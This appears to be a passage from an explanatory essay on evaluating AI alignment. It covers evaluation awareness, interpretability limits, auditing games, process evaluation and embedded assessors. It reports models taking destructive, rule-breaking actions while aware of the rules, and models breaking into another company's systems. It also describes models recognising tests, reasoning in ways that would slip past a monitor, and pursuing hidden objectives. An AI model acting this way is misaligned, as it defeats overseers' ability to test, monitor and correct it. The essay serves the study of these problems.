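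Written reasoning can mislead in a similar way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave about whether the target was real. All 15 supported the conclusion that it was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning. In a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's invalid reasoning would have justified it.

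### Making tests harder to recognise

The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* describes several remedies. Developers can make tests more like real use, keep information about testing out of the training data, or suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. AISI has taken the first approach by building a tool that simulates realistic deployment environments.

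Filtering the training data may not be enough to stop a model from recognising tests. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher describes an experiment on training models not to scheme. The team removed every example that showed awareness of being tested, but the awareness still increased during a short training run. Selecting the candidate that mentions tests least often would favour a model that recognises tests without mentioning them, which would be harder to detect than a model that mentions them.

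The LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave an "Uncertain" rating to Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals. METR's reason was that artificial situations designed to tempt a model are less informative when the model can recognise them.

Monitoring a model in real use avoids the artificiality of tests, but it can find a problem only after deployment has begun. It may also be getting less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

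### What looking inside adds

Access to a model's weights can reveal things that its behaviour doesn't. Anyone who reads the weights of the hospital's disease model (1, 0) and smudge model (0, 1) can tell them apart without testing them on a patient from another scanner. This works because somebody has already labelled the two inputs. In a language model, researchers have to work out what the internal quantities represent.

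*Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* describes a method that finds a pattern of internal activity related to test awareness in several open models, then strengthens or weakens it to see how each model's behaviour changes. The intervention significantly affected safety behaviour, and the effect differed between models. A developer could use the same method on its candidate models and prefer one whose behaviour hardly changed. The result would be convincing only if the intervention had removed all of the model's suspicion that it was being tested and nothing else.

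Internal evidence can also show whether a model recognises that it is misbehaving. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. The actions alone could have been mistakes, but Anthropic also reports that the model's internal activity indicated awareness that they broke the rules.

In an auditing game, one group of researchers hides a problem in a model and others try to find it. In a 2025 game, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to give answers that reward models overrate. They asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not.

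The game shows that extra access can help a great deal, but not how much of that help came from looking inside the model, because the successful teams also searched the training data and experimented with prompts. The teams also had good reason to think there was something to find. When auditors examine a real candidate and find nothing, they can't tell whether the model is aligned or their methods missed the problem. A developer could estimate the chance of a miss by having the same auditors examine models with known hidden objectives, but those objectives may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. In theory, a flaw could also be undetectable by any practical test. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who controls training can plant such a flaw in certain kinds of model.

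Several explanations of a model's workings may all look correct, forming a Rashomon set of explanations. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues studied this in networks small enough to check the possible explanations systematically. They found that several different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, that one part could have several interpretations, and that different algorithms could match the same internal activity.

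For example, suppose a tiny network has two yes-or-no inputs and two internal units. Unit A switches on when at least one input is on, and unit B switches on when both are. The output is A minus B, so it is 1 when exactly one input is on. One researcher might say that the network combines the logical operations "or" and "and", while another might say that it counts the inputs that are on and checks whether the total is one. Both accounts correctly predict the value of every unit for every input, and the effect of switching a unit off. They would lead to different predictions only for a larger network with a third input.

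This ambiguity is often harmless. An engineer who wants to predict the small network's output can use either account. The ambiguity matters when the explanations lead to different predictions about new situations. Suppose auditors find a pattern of activity that appears whenever a language model refuses a dangerous request. They might label it "wants to prevent harm" when "expects a penalty" fits just as well, and the two labels suggest different behaviour when no penalty is likely. To decide between them, the auditors would need a situation where the model expects harm or a penalty but not both, much as the hospital needed a patient from another scanner.

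### Testing the training process

In the talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Kalai (2025), a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposed evaluating the process that produces a model instead of the finished model. He defined an alignment process as the code that trains a model and is meant to align it. Researchers would run this code in many simulated environments, each with its own synthetic training data and simulated people. For each environment, they would write a program to check whether the resulting model failed, for instance by taking control from the simulated people.

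A simulation can run until a disaster happens, which nobody could allow in reality. Evaluation awareness might also be less of a problem, since a model trained only on data from one simulated world would have little to compare that world with.

The guarantee has the same form as the 3/n bound. If 300 environments drawn at random produce no failures, then with 95% confidence the process fails in at most about 1% of environments from the same source. The guarantee is useful only if the real world could plausibly have come from that source too. Kalai argues that a broad range of imperfect simulations is safer than one detailed simulation, which gives no guarantee if it is wrong. He acknowledges that the simulators could be too simple or their failure criteria too strict.

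Computing time is the more immediate obstacle, because every environment needs its own training run. Chang and colleagues put pretraining a model with one billion weights at 745 GPU-hours, so 300 runs would take about 224,000 GPU-hours. With seven billion weights, they would take about 4.5 million. Researchers could test a process on small models and use it on a large one, but they would have to assume that it works the same way at both sizes.

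A good result would also describe the process rather than the particular model a developer deploys. Chang and colleagues found that even repeating a run with its original seed produced a noticeably different model. Process evaluation is therefore most useful for estimating the base rate, which the developer can combine with tests of the chosen model.

Anthropic already uses both kinds of evidence. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely in the models it covers. The argument draws on experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training processes, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the covered models, and tests of those models. Each of these arguments alone supports only a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

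Tests of the current models and the record of earlier models together justify a stronger conclusion only if they aren't likely to be wrong for the same reason. Evaluation awareness could be such a reason, because it could make the current models look better in tests and could have done the same for the earlier ones. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

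### Assessors inside the laboratories

A developer has a stake in the results of its own tests, and outsiders usually see little of how it chose a model. Before Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) evaluated the model's ability to carry out AI research, under an unpaid agreement. METR had access to the model through an API, and Anthropic gave it some further information, including answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version.

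Such an evaluator can test the finished model, but can't correct for the winner's curse without knowing how many candidates the developer trained and which tests it used to choose among them. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue for embedded assessors, who have employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents and usually work in its offices. Inspectors already work on site in banking, nuclear power and food production. Embedded assessors could count the discarded candidates and check whether the developer had already used the tests it described as new.

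The first trials were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which its models had broken into another company's systems. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

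Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments that cover a model's alignment throughout its development and use, and the monitoring and security of internal agents. Assessors should get any information they request unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing, and should publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would see each report first and could remove narrowly defined sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The assessors would state whether the removals affected their conclusions and could take serious concerns to the company's board or another oversight body.

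Both companies have since made longer-term arrangements. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. These organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

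Embedded assessors still depend on alignment tests that a model may recognise. They can confirm that a developer followed its stated selection procedure, but test results that misled the developer may mislead them too. Their best additional evidence may be logs of models doing the company's ordinary work, where a model is less likely to treat a task as a test. They can compare those logs with the test results that led the developer to choose the model.
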